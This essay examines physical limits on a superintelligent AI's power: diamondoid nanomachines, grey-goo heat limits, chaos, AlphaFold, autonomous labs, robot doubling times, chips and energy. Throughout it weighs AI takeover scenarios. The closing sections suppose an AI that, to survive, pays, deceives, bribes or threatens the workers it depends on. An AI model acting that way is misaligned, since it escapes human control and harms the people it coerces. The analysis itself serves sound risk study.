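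Almost all of its work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface, bonds them to it and pulls away. titotal compares this to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand off. The calculations showed that pulling the atoms back up took less energy than leaving them behind. The tool failed in four out of five simulated attempts with a germanium tip and in every attempt with a silicon tip. Two tools would also fuse and become useless if they touched.

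The collaboration's only experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, began work on diamond in 2008 and gave up after ten months with just a few blurred images of the surface. The probe tip kept losing its shape, and each time the team had to move it to a metal sample, repair it and bring it back. Diamond surfaces were also hard to prepare. The team then turned to silicon, where it used the probe to flip a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing a single pair of carbon atoms on diamond.

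Other kinds of molecular machine have done better. Chemists have built a molecular arm that picks up another molecule, moves it and releases it when the acidity of the solution changes, and a DNA device has targeted tumours in mice. Both work much more like living cells than like Drexler's factories. titotal found barely any research on diamond itself after 2013. A reader discussing *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* on the forum LessWrong wrote that two or perhaps three private companies were still pursuing the technology, but did not point to any results. titotal guessed that the technology would take at least 60 years at the current pace, if it is possible at all. Moriarty also thought Yudkowsky's scenario was very far off.

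### What simulation leaves out

A superintelligence would work faster than the current pace, but titotal doubts that it could do without experiments, because nobody can exactly solve the equations that govern atoms except in the smallest cases. The electrons in a molecule all affect one another, so an exact calculation has to consider every combination of their positions. On a coarse grid with ten points along each axis, one electron has 1,000 possible positions. The ten electrons in a water molecule have 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, combinations, and the twenty electrons in two water molecules have 10⁶⁰.

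Chemists therefore use approximations. With the most common one, density functional theory, computing time typically grows with the cube of the number of electrons. If 100 electrons take a minute, 10,000 take almost two years. The approximation can also change the answer. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool left the carbon atoms on the surface every time, which titotal found hard to believe. An experiment could settle the disagreement, but nobody has managed to do one.

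But engineers rarely need an exact answer. They build bridges without calculating the position of every atom. Drexler argued in his 1981 paper that designing a new protein could be easier than predicting how a natural one folds, because the designer can choose a protein that folds predictably. A superintelligence could likewise restrict itself to designs it could simulate well, with generous margins for error. It might also find much better approximations than chemists have.

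This weakens titotal's argument but does not refute it, because a designer has to know what to simulate. None of the calculations for the carbon tool covered preparing diamond surfaces or repairing probe tips, the two problems that stopped Moriarty's team. A superintelligence might have anticipated both from published work on microscopes, but it would be less likely to anticipate every such problem in a machine unlike any that people have built.

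### What the defenders say

Kokotajlo replied that titotal had missed the main question, which was what a million superintelligences could achieve in a few years, not how human research was going. He put the chance of their producing some very powerful kind of nanofactory at about 50 per cent, and the chance that it would be made of diamond at 5 per cent. He described these figures as wild guesses.

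titotal and Kokotajlo both thought it at least 95 per cent likely that some self-copying machine more impressive than a bacterium is possible, but they disagreed about how quickly an AI could do the experiments. titotal argued that people in a laboratory work at human speed, and that people would need several years to build an automated one. Kokotajlo thought that the people would serve only as actuators, and that a specialised laboratory might take less than a year if the AIs had "an obedient human nation of servants".

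An AI with an obedient nation already has workers, factories, electricity and an army. If it needs all of these to invent molecular machines, the machines do not explain how an AI with few means could gain many, which is much of what they were supposed to show. Kokotajlo did not claim that they would. He said the work need not be covert and would probably be much harder if it were, whereas Yudkowsky's scenario depends on nobody noticing.

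Yudkowsky commented that he had mostly stopped saying "diamondoid", because the word made people worry about the lack of a known way to assemble diamond. He now preferred "covalently bonded", which refers to the strong bonds found in diamond and many other materials. Another reader, Muireall, pointed out that giving up diamond would mean giving up the stiffness that would let the parts work with atomic precision. Softer machines would have to rely on chance collisions and constant repair, as cells do, and would probably have many of the same limitations.

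Several people on LessWrong objected that the diamond machines were only an example, and that showing a skilled saboteur cannot blow up a ship's boilers does not make the ship safe. Others replied that it should make the passengers a little less worried, particularly if people had chosen the boilers as their clearest example. A calculation supports this reply. Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure that the saboteur has some way to sink the ship and thinks that, if so, each proposed way has a one in four chance of working. Learning that one proposal fails should lower the 80 per cent to 75 per cent, and ten independent failures should lower it to about 18 per cent.

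### Freitas's limits on self-copying machines

Even if someone built such machines, physics would limit how fast they could spread. The best-known fear, called the "grey goo" problem, is that they would turn all living matter into copies of themselves. If each machine took 100 seconds to copy itself and nothing else limited them, the descendants of a single machine could do this in about two hours. Freitas worked out what would slow them down.

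Travel and materials are relatively weak limits. Machines drifting on the wind from a single place would take about 30 days to cover the Earth, or less if they started from many places. They would also need elements that are scarce in living things, and waiting for enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, though a different design might need less. Living things face the same problem, and *Grey goo is unlikely* notes that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria.

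Heat is a much stronger limit. Breaking chemical bonds and making new ones releases energy, which Freitas puts at about 100 million joules per kilogram of machine for foreseeable designs. The Earth can get rid of the extra heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates faster only if it gets warmer. The shortest time for the final doubling of the machines is therefore

t = E/(AεσT⁴ − S).

E is the energy they release during that doubling, A is the area of the Earth's surface, and S is the sunlight it absorbs, 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. T is the surface temperature in kelvin, σ is a physical constant, and ε, here 0.97, measures how well the surface radiates. With 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, E is up to 5 × 10²³ joules, about 800 times humanity's annual energy use. The table gives the resulting times for Freitas's realistic figure and for Drexler's theoretical minimum, which is a thousand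 times lower.

| Average surface temperature | Final doubling at 100 million joules per kg | Final doubling at 0.1 million joules per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 285 K, or 4°C warmer | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K, or 19°C warmer | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 373 K, where water boils | 2 weeks | 20 minutes |

Freitas concludes that machines of a realistic design would either spread slowly or be detectable by their heat, so people who kept watch would have time to respond. He knew of no design that came close to the theoretical minimum. Living things are not close to it either, even after billions of years of evolution. Plants and other photosynthetic organisms use about 38 million joules for each kilogram of carbon they fix.

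The heat limit does not protect people from every kind of machine, though. By Freitas's figures, machines that copied themselves every 100 seconds could reach about 50 million tonnes before they had to slow down to keep the Earth below 300 K. That is only 0.001 per cent of living matter, but machines meant to kill people, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, would not need to consume the rest. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list reply, adds that the technology would change warfare earlier, through better aircraft and easier production of nuclear weapons. Freitas's calculation is therefore strong evidence against a sudden, unnoticed end of the biosphere, but much weaker evidence against other uses of the same technology.

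### Thinkism and the returns to intelligence

In a 2008 essay, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave the name "thinkism" to the belief that enough intelligence can solve such problems by itself. His examples were curing cancer and extending life. Nobody can find out how cells age just by thinking about it, however clever they are, because the existing data do not contain the answer. Someone has to do experiments, and many of them take as long as the cells or people take to age. Simulations can run faster than reality only because they leave things out.

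Amodei accepts much of this. The speed of the outside world and the need for data are two of the five limits he lists, and he writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". But he rejects the opposite extreme, that better-than-human intelligence adds very little. Sceptics in biology often say that AI can analyse data but cannot produce more or better data. Amodei replies that he has a different kind of AI in mind, a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new ways to measure things.

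He gives several reasons to expect progress in biology to speed up tenfold. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or patience. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so large numbers of researchers could work on them at once.

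This last reason strongly affects how long a project takes. Suppose a project needs 100 experiments that each take a week. If they are independent, an AI with enough laboratory space can finish in a week. If each one depends on the previous result, the project takes almost two years, however much equipment the AI has. Better choices might reduce the sequence to 20 experiments, and a new method might shorten each from a week to a day. Together, these would cut the project to 20 days, though the AI would still have to run all 20 experiments. Amodei's example of a new method is a test on cells that replaces one on live animals.

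A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thought Amodei was still too cautious, and asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or avoid most of his bottlenecks. Nobody can be confident of that in general, but finding a way around a bottleneck usually takes experiments or equipment too. For instance, before researchers can rely on a test on cells instead of animals, they have to compare its results with results from animals.

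### How chaos limits prediction

No amount of skill gets round one of Amodei's limits, the unpredictability of chaotic systems. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose they grow tenfold in each unit of time, so that an initial error e becomes e × 10ᵗ after t units. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size L, it remains useful for

t = log₁₀(L/e)

units. If L is one kilometre and the initial error is one metre, the forecast lasts three units. Measuring ten times better, to within ten centimetres, buys one more unit. Measuring a million times better, to within a thousandth of a millimetre, buys six more. The forecast then lasts three times as long, for a million times the precision.

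Better computers do not help much either, because rounding errors and flaws in the model grow in the same way. In recent decades, better satellites, computers and models have together extended useful weather forecasts by only about one day per decade. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the weather is even harder to predict than the formula implies, because errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones. If so, each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before, and there may be a final limit of around two weeks.

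Chaos prevents only some kinds of prediction. The pressure in a tyre is easy to predict, even though nobody can follow a particular air molecule through more than a few collisions. An agent that can keep measuring and correcting also doesn't need a long forecast, as Touchette and Lloyd's simulation of a chaotic equation showed. And a designer can avoid chaos by using stiff parts that move in only one way, which was one of Drexler's reasons for choosing diamond. Chaos is therefore a weak reason to think that a superintelligence could not design a molecular machine, but a better reason to think that no AI could work out in advance everything that would happen once its machines interacted with the weather, human bodies and human decisions. To be sure of those effects, an AI would have to run trials, which people might notice.

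### AlphaFold and the data behind it

Computation has already replaced a great deal of experiment in finding the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which can take months or years to find by experiment. In 2020 Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes in a contest that used experimental results not yet published. For about two thirds of the proteins, its predictions were roughly as accurate as experiments. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for over 200 million proteins, almost every one known to science. Two DeepMind researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

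Yudkowsky regards AlphaFold's success as a warning to sceptics. He wrote in 2022 that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without a computer the size of a planet, and that he had heard less of this since AlphaFold. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks useful prediction is impossible because the exact equations are so hard to solve. AlphaFold recognises patterns that link a protein's sequence to its shape, without solving those equations.

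AlphaFold 2 learned from experiments. It drew on huge collections of genetic sequences and on the Protein Data Bank, which researchers began in 1971 and which held about 170,000 measured structures when the program was trained. The bank's operators put the average cost of redoing one structure at about $100,000, so redoing them all would cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold has produced more than a thousand predictions for each measured structure, but this does not show what a program could do without the measurements.

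No such archive exists for diamond machines. Moriarty's team obtained a few poor images, so an AI would have little experimental data in which to find patterns. It could train on simulations instead, but would inherit their errors. Protein machines are a more plausible starting point for an AI that works mainly by thought. The other half of the 2024 prize went to David Baker, who uses computers to design proteins that do not exist in nature. Researchers in his field still make and test their designs, because a protein with the right shape may not do the right job.

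### An autonomous laboratory

A 2026 project shows how an AI can combine thought with large numbers of experiments. OpenAI connected its model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was to find a cheaper way to make a protein without living cells, by mixing DNA, cell extract and dozens of other ingredients. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, robots prepared them, and the model used the results to design the next round.

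*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) reports tests of 29,527 different mixtures in six rounds over six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives a higher total of more than 36,000. The best mixture produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698, and yielded 27 per cent more protein per litre.

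The first round tested what GPT-5 could do by thought alone. With no laboratory data or internet access, it designed about 7,500 mixtures from what it had learned in training. Each later round produced a cheaper mixture. GPT-5 suggested several ingredients that were important in the previous record before it saw the paper describing that record, but it needed the experiments to find out which combinations worked.

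Besides carrying supplies, staff changed some of the ingredients so that the robots could measure them more accurately, after GPT-5 flagged inconsistent results. They also bought chemicals that it suggested. Between the second and third rounds of feedback, they switched to a different DNA design, improved the cell extract, and gave the model internet access and the paper on the previous record. The cost then fell sharply. Smith and colleagues credit the drop to these changes together, so it is unclear how much of it came from GPT-5's choices. The previous record is also another group's published figure, from a different laboratory. OpenAI acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system, and that the work still needed experienced operators.

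Each mixture had to react for about 20 hours. Running almost 30,000 of them one after another would have taken 67 years, but the project tested many at once. Its six consecutive rounds needed only five days of reaction time, less than 3 per cent of the six months the project took. Most of the rest went on preparation, queues, repairs and improvements, which better automation could shorten. In this case the speed of the chemistry was far from the main limit, contrary to what Kelly's argument would suggest. But the project had picked a process that avoids the wait for cells to grow, and many questions in medicine offer no such shortcut.

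### Novices with an AI adviser

An AI without a robotic laboratory would need people to do the laboratory work, and they might not be able to follow its instructions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. They worked alone for eight weeks, with no training on the equipment, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

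Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks that formed the core of the process, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent, and got further on average in all the tasks. When Hong and colleagues combined the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6 times.

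Some of the difficulty came from the models' advice, which often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. The trial ended in August 2025, and newer models may do better. But both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because much of what they lacked was easier to learn by watching someone do it. The people with AI also considered it less helpful at the end of the study than near the beginning.

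These results count against the idea that an AI could use anyone at all as an actuator, at least with the models of 2025. But Kokotajlo's obedient nation would include trained technicians, and an AI with money could try to hire some. The trial does not show how well technicians would do, and people who know what a procedure is for are more likely to ask why someone wants it done.

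## Robots, factories and power plants: how fast physical capacity can grow

Skilled technicians are limited in number, and so are the robots that might do their work. But factories can make more robots, and robots can help build more factories. A set of machines that made all its own parts would be a larger, slower version of the molecular replicators Drexler imagined, built from ordinary steel and motors. How fast such machines could multiply depends on their doubling time.

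### What sets a doubling time

If a stock of N₀ machines doubles every T years, the number after t years is

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

Going from ten million robots to ten billion is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. That takes about ten years if the number of robots doubles every year, and a little under two years if it doubles every ten weeks.

Today's growth is much slower. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories worldwide installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024. At that rate, making ten billion would take over 18,000 years. The number in use, about 4.7 million, was growing by 9 per cent a year, a rate that would double it in eight years.

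Suppose that one robot takes 4,000 hours of robot labour to build, including a share of the labour needed to build the mines, factories and power plants behind it. A robot that works 8,000 hours a year can add two more each year. If all the robots do this work, their number doubles in ln 2/2 years, or about four months. If half of them do something else, doubling takes about eight months.

Delays matter too, because a factory produces nothing until someone finishes it. Let r be the number of robots that one robot's labour can add in a year, and suppose each new robot starts work L years after the labour that went into it. The growth rate g then satisfies

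g = r e^(−gL).

With r = 2 and a delay of one year, the doubling time rises from four months to ten. Getting it back to four would require robots that need about one-seventh as much labour. But growth stays exponential even with long delays, because builders can start many projects at once. With a five-year delay, the doubling time is only about two years.

Energy sets a similar limit. If a solar panel needs a year to generate the energy it took to make, and all its output goes into making more panels, the number of panels doubles in about eight months. If half the output goes to robots and smelters instead, doubling takes about 17 months.

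All the essential parts of such a system have to grow together. Ten billion robots that drew 500 watts each would need 5 terawatts (trillion watts), more than all the world's power plants now generate on average. If the robots doubled every ten weeks, the last doubling would require another 2.5 terawatts within ten weeks, about twice the generating capacity of the United States. The number of working robots could therefore keep doubling every ten weeks only if power plants could double as fast.

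### NASA's lunar factory

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), NASA's report on a 1980 summer study, includes a design for a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. A 100-ton "seed" would use local materials to build a duplicate within a year. NASA's summary of the chapter on this design, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), describes a factory that people could control remotely and reprogram to make other products. Its copies could also copy themselves.

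*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book by Freitas and Merkle, recounts a NASA working group's example of why a plant that can copy itself would be useful. A 100-ton plant on the Moon that could not copy itself would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, or about 167 tons a year. If the plant and its copies instead spent the first ten years doubling in number every year, the resulting 1,024 plants could make the solar cells in another six years.

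The hard part is achieving full closure, which means that a factory can make all its own parts, in the right quantities, from raw materials. To demonstrate this, the designers would have had to list every screw, washer and spring in the factory and show that it could make them all within a year.

Even a small gap in closure requires imports that double with each doubling of the factories. If the lunar factory could make 96 per cent of its own mass and had to import the rest, mainly computer chips, the first copy would need four tons from Earth and the tenth doubling would need about 2,000 tons. The supply of chips would then determine how fast the factories could multiply. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the NASA group also considered less ambitious designs, including ones in which people would direct the machinery from Earth, supervise it, or live in the factory and help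 it replicate.

Nobody has built such a factory on the Moon or on Earth. The Japanese company Fanuc comes closest in one respect, because its robots have assembled other robots since 2001 and can work unattended for up to 30 days. But the robots depend on outside suppliers for materials and parts, and people still have to set up and repair them.

### The case for an industrial explosion

Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, use the term "industrial explosion" for very fast growth driven by AI and robots. They expect AI systems to direct human workers at first. Robots would then replace the workers, and better technology would keep shortening the doubling time.

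Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast the number of robots could grow. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), assumes the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate machinery. People have handled radioactive material and built underwater structures by remote control for decades, so the machines already work well under a skilled operator.

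Binder expects robots to be cheap. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, day and night, pays for itself in six weeks. This does not mean that the number of robots could double every six weeks, because the calculation values a robot's work at human wages, and the value of that work would fall as robots became common.

For the physical growth rate, Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth they allow. With a single industry, the calculation would be simple. Let a be the share of output that the industry uses up in materials and worn-out equipment, and let b be the value of the equipment it needs, measured in years of output. If it reinvests everything else, it grows at the rate

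g = (1 − a)/b.

For example, if a is 0.5 and b is 0.7, output doubles in just under a year. Binder did the equivalent calculation using 2017 US government data for 402 industries, adding the robots and chips that would replace workers. He found a doubling time of about one year, or well under two years with construction delays. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changed the result, because they are a small part of total output.

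Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have no workers to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder estimates that an automated economy would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half its output.

Growth would be slower in the first few years. If AGI arrived now, there would be very few suitable robots and a shortage of the machine tools for making them. In Binder's model of the transition, overall production takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again. Robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

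In Binder's model, large increases in the cost of mining raw materials would do little to slow growth, because mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Binder expects that without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

These figures assume that machines can do all the necessary work and that owners reinvest most of what the machines produce. The tables also group equipment into broad categories measured in dollars, which can hide a shortage of one essential machine. A factory that makes a million dollars' worth of lathes cannot switch to making a million dollars' worth of chip-making tools. As Binder points out, his figures may also be too cautious, because he assumes no new technology and production methods designed around human workers.

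### How far energy use could grow

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a Forethought research note, estimate that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures, or between 11 and 12 doublings. Collecting all the Sun's light in space would allow another billionfold increase, or about 30 more doublings. They call their methods rough, and the estimates don't cover how long the growth would take.

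Waste heat could be a problem much sooner. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, points out that energy from nuclear fusion or from solar panels in space would eventually warm the Earth. Freitas's formula for how the planet radiates heat implies that about 2,500 terawatts of extra heat would raise the surface temperature by 1°C, before counting climate feedbacks that would make the warming worse. This is about 125 times humanity's present energy use, or seven doublings. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway.

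Pueyo also argues that very advanced technology could turn mineral shortages into an energy shortage, since machines with enough power could recover metals scattered through the environment. But recovery could take an enormous amount of energy, and electronics use many scarce elements. He therefore thinks human workers, whose bodies consist of common elements, might sometimes remain cheaper than machines.

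### Weak links

The Stanford economist Charles Jones expects growth to accelerate much more gradually. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes him as saying that people now have about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet are not 100 million times as productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) attributes this to "weak links", the tasks that hold everything else back. For example, someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

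Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model of the economy around this idea. If Yᵢ is the amount of each task that gets done, total output in a simple version of their model is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^(−7/3))^(−3/7).

The exponents reflect an assumption that doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another. Suppose there are ten equally important tasks, with one worker on each. If machines can do nine of the tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, output rises only 2.7-fold, because the tenth still has only one worker. If the other nine workers then move to the tenth task, output reaches 27 times its original level.

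Binder uses the same reasoning to argue that a few hard-to-automate tasks would not matter much at first. If humans had to do one task in 20, he writes, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This assumes that people can learn the remaining tasks quickly. The argument also doesn't apply to bottlenecks unrelated to labour, such as the years it takes to get a permit.

Growth could therefore still be very fast despite weak links, depending on how soon machines take over the last essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate this from past trends. In their first simulation, machines keep improving relative to workers by 3.6 percentage points a year, the rate seen across US business. Growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than if growth had not accelerated.

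In the second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless some tasks always need people. Income can't become infinite in reality, so physical limits would have to slow growth before then.

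The paper is a preliminary draft, and its data on past automation are weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". Past trends may also be a poor guide to an AI that could learn many tasks at once. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's response to a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, largely because the author expects automation sooner.

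Jones and Binder disagree less than their figures suggest, because Jones and Tonetti ask how long it will take to automate everything, whereas Binder asks what happens once AI can do all the cognitive work. Decades of moderate growth could come before a period in which physical output doubled every year or two. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* questions the assumption that a shortage of highly skilled workers is the main limit on technological progress. If it isn't, even a vast number of AI experts might speed up progress less than many people expect.

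### Chips, permits and construction

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, look more closely at the factories and power plants that AI would need. They estimate a 0.4 per cent chance that, by 2043, AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The table gives their estimates of how long it takes to obtain chips and electricity.

| What the buyer needs | Approximate time |
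|---|---|
| 1,000 AI chips | Weeks to months |
| 100,000 AI chips | Months to years |
| 10 million AI chips | 3–5 years, to build new factories |
| 1 billion AI chips | Many years, to expand the whole supply chain |
| A wind or solar farm | 2 years |
| A plant that burns fuel | 4 years |
| A nuclear power plant | 10 years |

Large orders for chips take so long partly because some steps have to happen in sequence. A chip factory needs special tools, and the toolmaker needs its own tools to make them. The machines that print the finest circuits come from one company, ASML in the Netherlands. Each costs about $200 million and has hundreds of thousands of components, and ASML had made only about 150 by late 2022.

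The chip shortage that began in 2020 shows that money cannot always shorten such delays. Car makers built about 11 million fewer vehicles in 2021 than they otherwise would have, and lost about $210 billion in sales. They needed only a small share of the world's chips, mostly older types, but supply still took about three years to catch up.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 46 per cent chance that the world could build enough chips and power plants in time. Most of the uncertainty is about how much computing AGI needs. They consider seven levels equally likely, from under 100,000 silicon wafers to over a billion. They put the chance of success at 98 per cent for the two lowest levels and less than 1 per cent for the two highest. Their overall forecast of 0.4 per cent depends much more on their other assumptions, and would rise only to about 0.9 per cent if chips and power were certain to be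 available.

The supply of AI chips has since grown faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. In early 2023, data-centre sales at Nvidia, the leading maker, were running at about $16 billion a year. They described continued growth of 50 per cent a year as aggressive. In the financial year to January 2025 these sales reached $115 billion, and have risen much further since. Part of the increase came from higher prices, so the number of chips grew less than sales did.

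By late 2026, however, physical supply was holding AI companies back. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, and the largest AI sites now draw close to a gigawatt each. AI chips are in short supply, and so is memory, because manufacturers have moved production towards the kind AI servers use.

Grid connections and permits also limit how fast physical capacity can grow. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin in 2022, and later rules require large new sites to provide their own generation. A company can often build a data centre faster than it can get a grid connection, and more intelligence would not by itself make an official approve the connection sooner. New mines can take more than ten years to go from discovery to production, partly because of permits.

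Binder expects regulations to slow the build-out but doubts that they could stop it. If one state or country refused automated factories, another could accept them and become much richer. This is a good argument against expecting a permanent worldwide ban. It is weaker for chip factories, since anyone building one elsewhere would still need equipment from a handful of suppliers, whose governments can block its export.

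### Whether superintelligence needs too much energy

In their preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan state that the energy needs of present-day chips "will prevent" superintelligence. In the published version, *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023), they call it highly unlikely in the foreseeable future with current kinds of computer.

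They multiply four numbers: the power a human brain uses, how much less efficient computers are than brains, the number of people the system has to surpass, and the margin by which it has to surpass them. The result is

12 W × (2.7 × 10¹³) × (8 × 10⁹) × 3 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴ W.

This is about 2 per cent of the Sun's output. To surpass a single brain, the system would still need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

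The second number comes from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which simulates parts of a mouse brain in great detail. Its computer used 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons, about 30,000 times slower than real time. Scaled up to a human brain, that would be 2.7 gigawatts, or 81 terawatts to run in real time. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2.3 × 10⁸, but Stiefel and Coggan give 9 × 10⁸, apparently because of an arithmetical error.

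The larger problem is using a detailed brain simulation to estimate how much computation intelligence requires. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes far more computation than adding two numbers. Stiefel and Coggan reply that any machine as intelligent as a brain must do as much computation as the brain, however it works, and that leaving out biological detail might reduce the computation needed by a factor of a thousand. But they have no evidence that thinking needs most of what the simulation includes. Leela beat masters at chess while running on a home computer. Stiefel and Coggan do not count such narrow skills as equivalent to human intelligence, but the example shows that a machine can match a brain's results without copying its methods.

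Davidson and colleagues estimate that current AI chips perform about 10 trillion operations per joule. The table combines that figure with several estimates of the computing power one human-level mind needs. The first is based on their estimate that a human performs the equivalent of 10²⁴ operations while learning, which the table spreads over 30 years.

| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | Power needed |
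|---|---|---|
| Human learning, Davidson and colleagues | 10¹⁵ | 100 W |
| Efficient future AI, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10¹⁶–10¹⁸ | 1–100 kW |
| Human brain, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10²⁰–10²¹ | 10–100 MW |
| Detailed simulation, Stiefel and Coggan | 4 × 10²³ | 44 GW |

Estimates of how much energy a human-level AI would need differ by a factor of over 400 million, so nobody knows the real figure. The detailed simulation would need 81 terawatts at the efficiency of the Blue Brain computer, which was about 5 billion operations per joule. Today's AI chips are almost 2,000 times more efficient, which would reduce that to only 44 gigawatts, but they calculate less precisely and might not suit this kind of simulation.

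Davidson and colleagues estimate that current chip technology could become about 200 times more efficient, and that Landauer's limit allows about 3 million times the efficiency of today's chips. Human-level intelligence can also run on very little power, since a whole person uses only about 100 watts, according to If Anyone Builds It's *But won’t we run out of data*.

Energy is therefore a poor reason to rule out superintelligence, but it limits how many AI systems can run at once. The 55 gigawatts that data centres now use could run 550 million human-level minds at 100 watts each, but only 550,000 at 100 kilowatts each. Running one such mind per person would take 800 gigawatts at the lower figure and 800 terawatts at the higher one, about 40 times humanity's total energy use.

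### The people who keep the machines running

The machines that AI runs on need constant human work. The table gives some examples.

| Place | What people do there | What happens if they stop |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants and grids | Supply fuel, inspect turbines, repair lines | Plants run out of fuel, and faults cut off more and more users |
| Chip factories | Service tools, deliver gases and chemicals | Production soon stops, but existing chips keep working |
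| Data centres | Replace servers, maintain cooling and backup power | Capacity shrinks, and a cooling failure can shut down a whole site |

Many of these workers are far from the machines they support. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote Mark Liu, then chair of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, as saying that its factories would not be operable if China seized them. He said they depend on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for everything from chemicals and spare parts to software and diagnosis. An AI that took over a chip factory would have the same problem.

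Without repairs, a complex site soon stops working. If a data centre has 100 parts it cannot run without, and each fails about once in ten years, one of them fails every five weeks on average. Duplicates and spares can postpone a shutdown, but someone has to install the spares.

An AI that wanted to survive could not get rid of people or lose their cooperation until machines could replace them. It would have to keep enough of them working by paying, deceiving or threatening them. This dependence would give people time to notice what was happening, but they could stop it only if they acted together. The AI might not need their consent, since workers have often kept power stations running under governments they hated.

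Binder expects this dependence to end because the machines that replace workers would be profitable. Companies and governments would build them for their own reasons, so an AI would not have to build them in secret. In his model, the automated part of the economy eventually needs no human labour and nothing else from the rest of the economy. His estimate of a doubling time does not show when that would happen, because machines would still need people as long as they could not make or repair even one essential component.

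Jones's weak links would then protect people as well as slow growth. If humans still did 1 per cent of the essential work, they could bring everything to a halt. But this protection would weaken as the number of jobs shrank, because an AI would find it much easier to bribe or threaten a few thousand specialists than hundreds of millions of workers. It might also stockpile enough spare parts to manage without human workers for a while.

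Humans could still control self-sufficient machines, since the owners could decide what the machines made and when to switch them off. But those owners might need other people much less. Binder points out that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped to keep rulers accountable. With full automation, a state could raise an army without needing its citizens to pay for it or fight in it. If output doubled every year, a country that started two years before a rival would also have four times the rival's production.

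### Destroying and building

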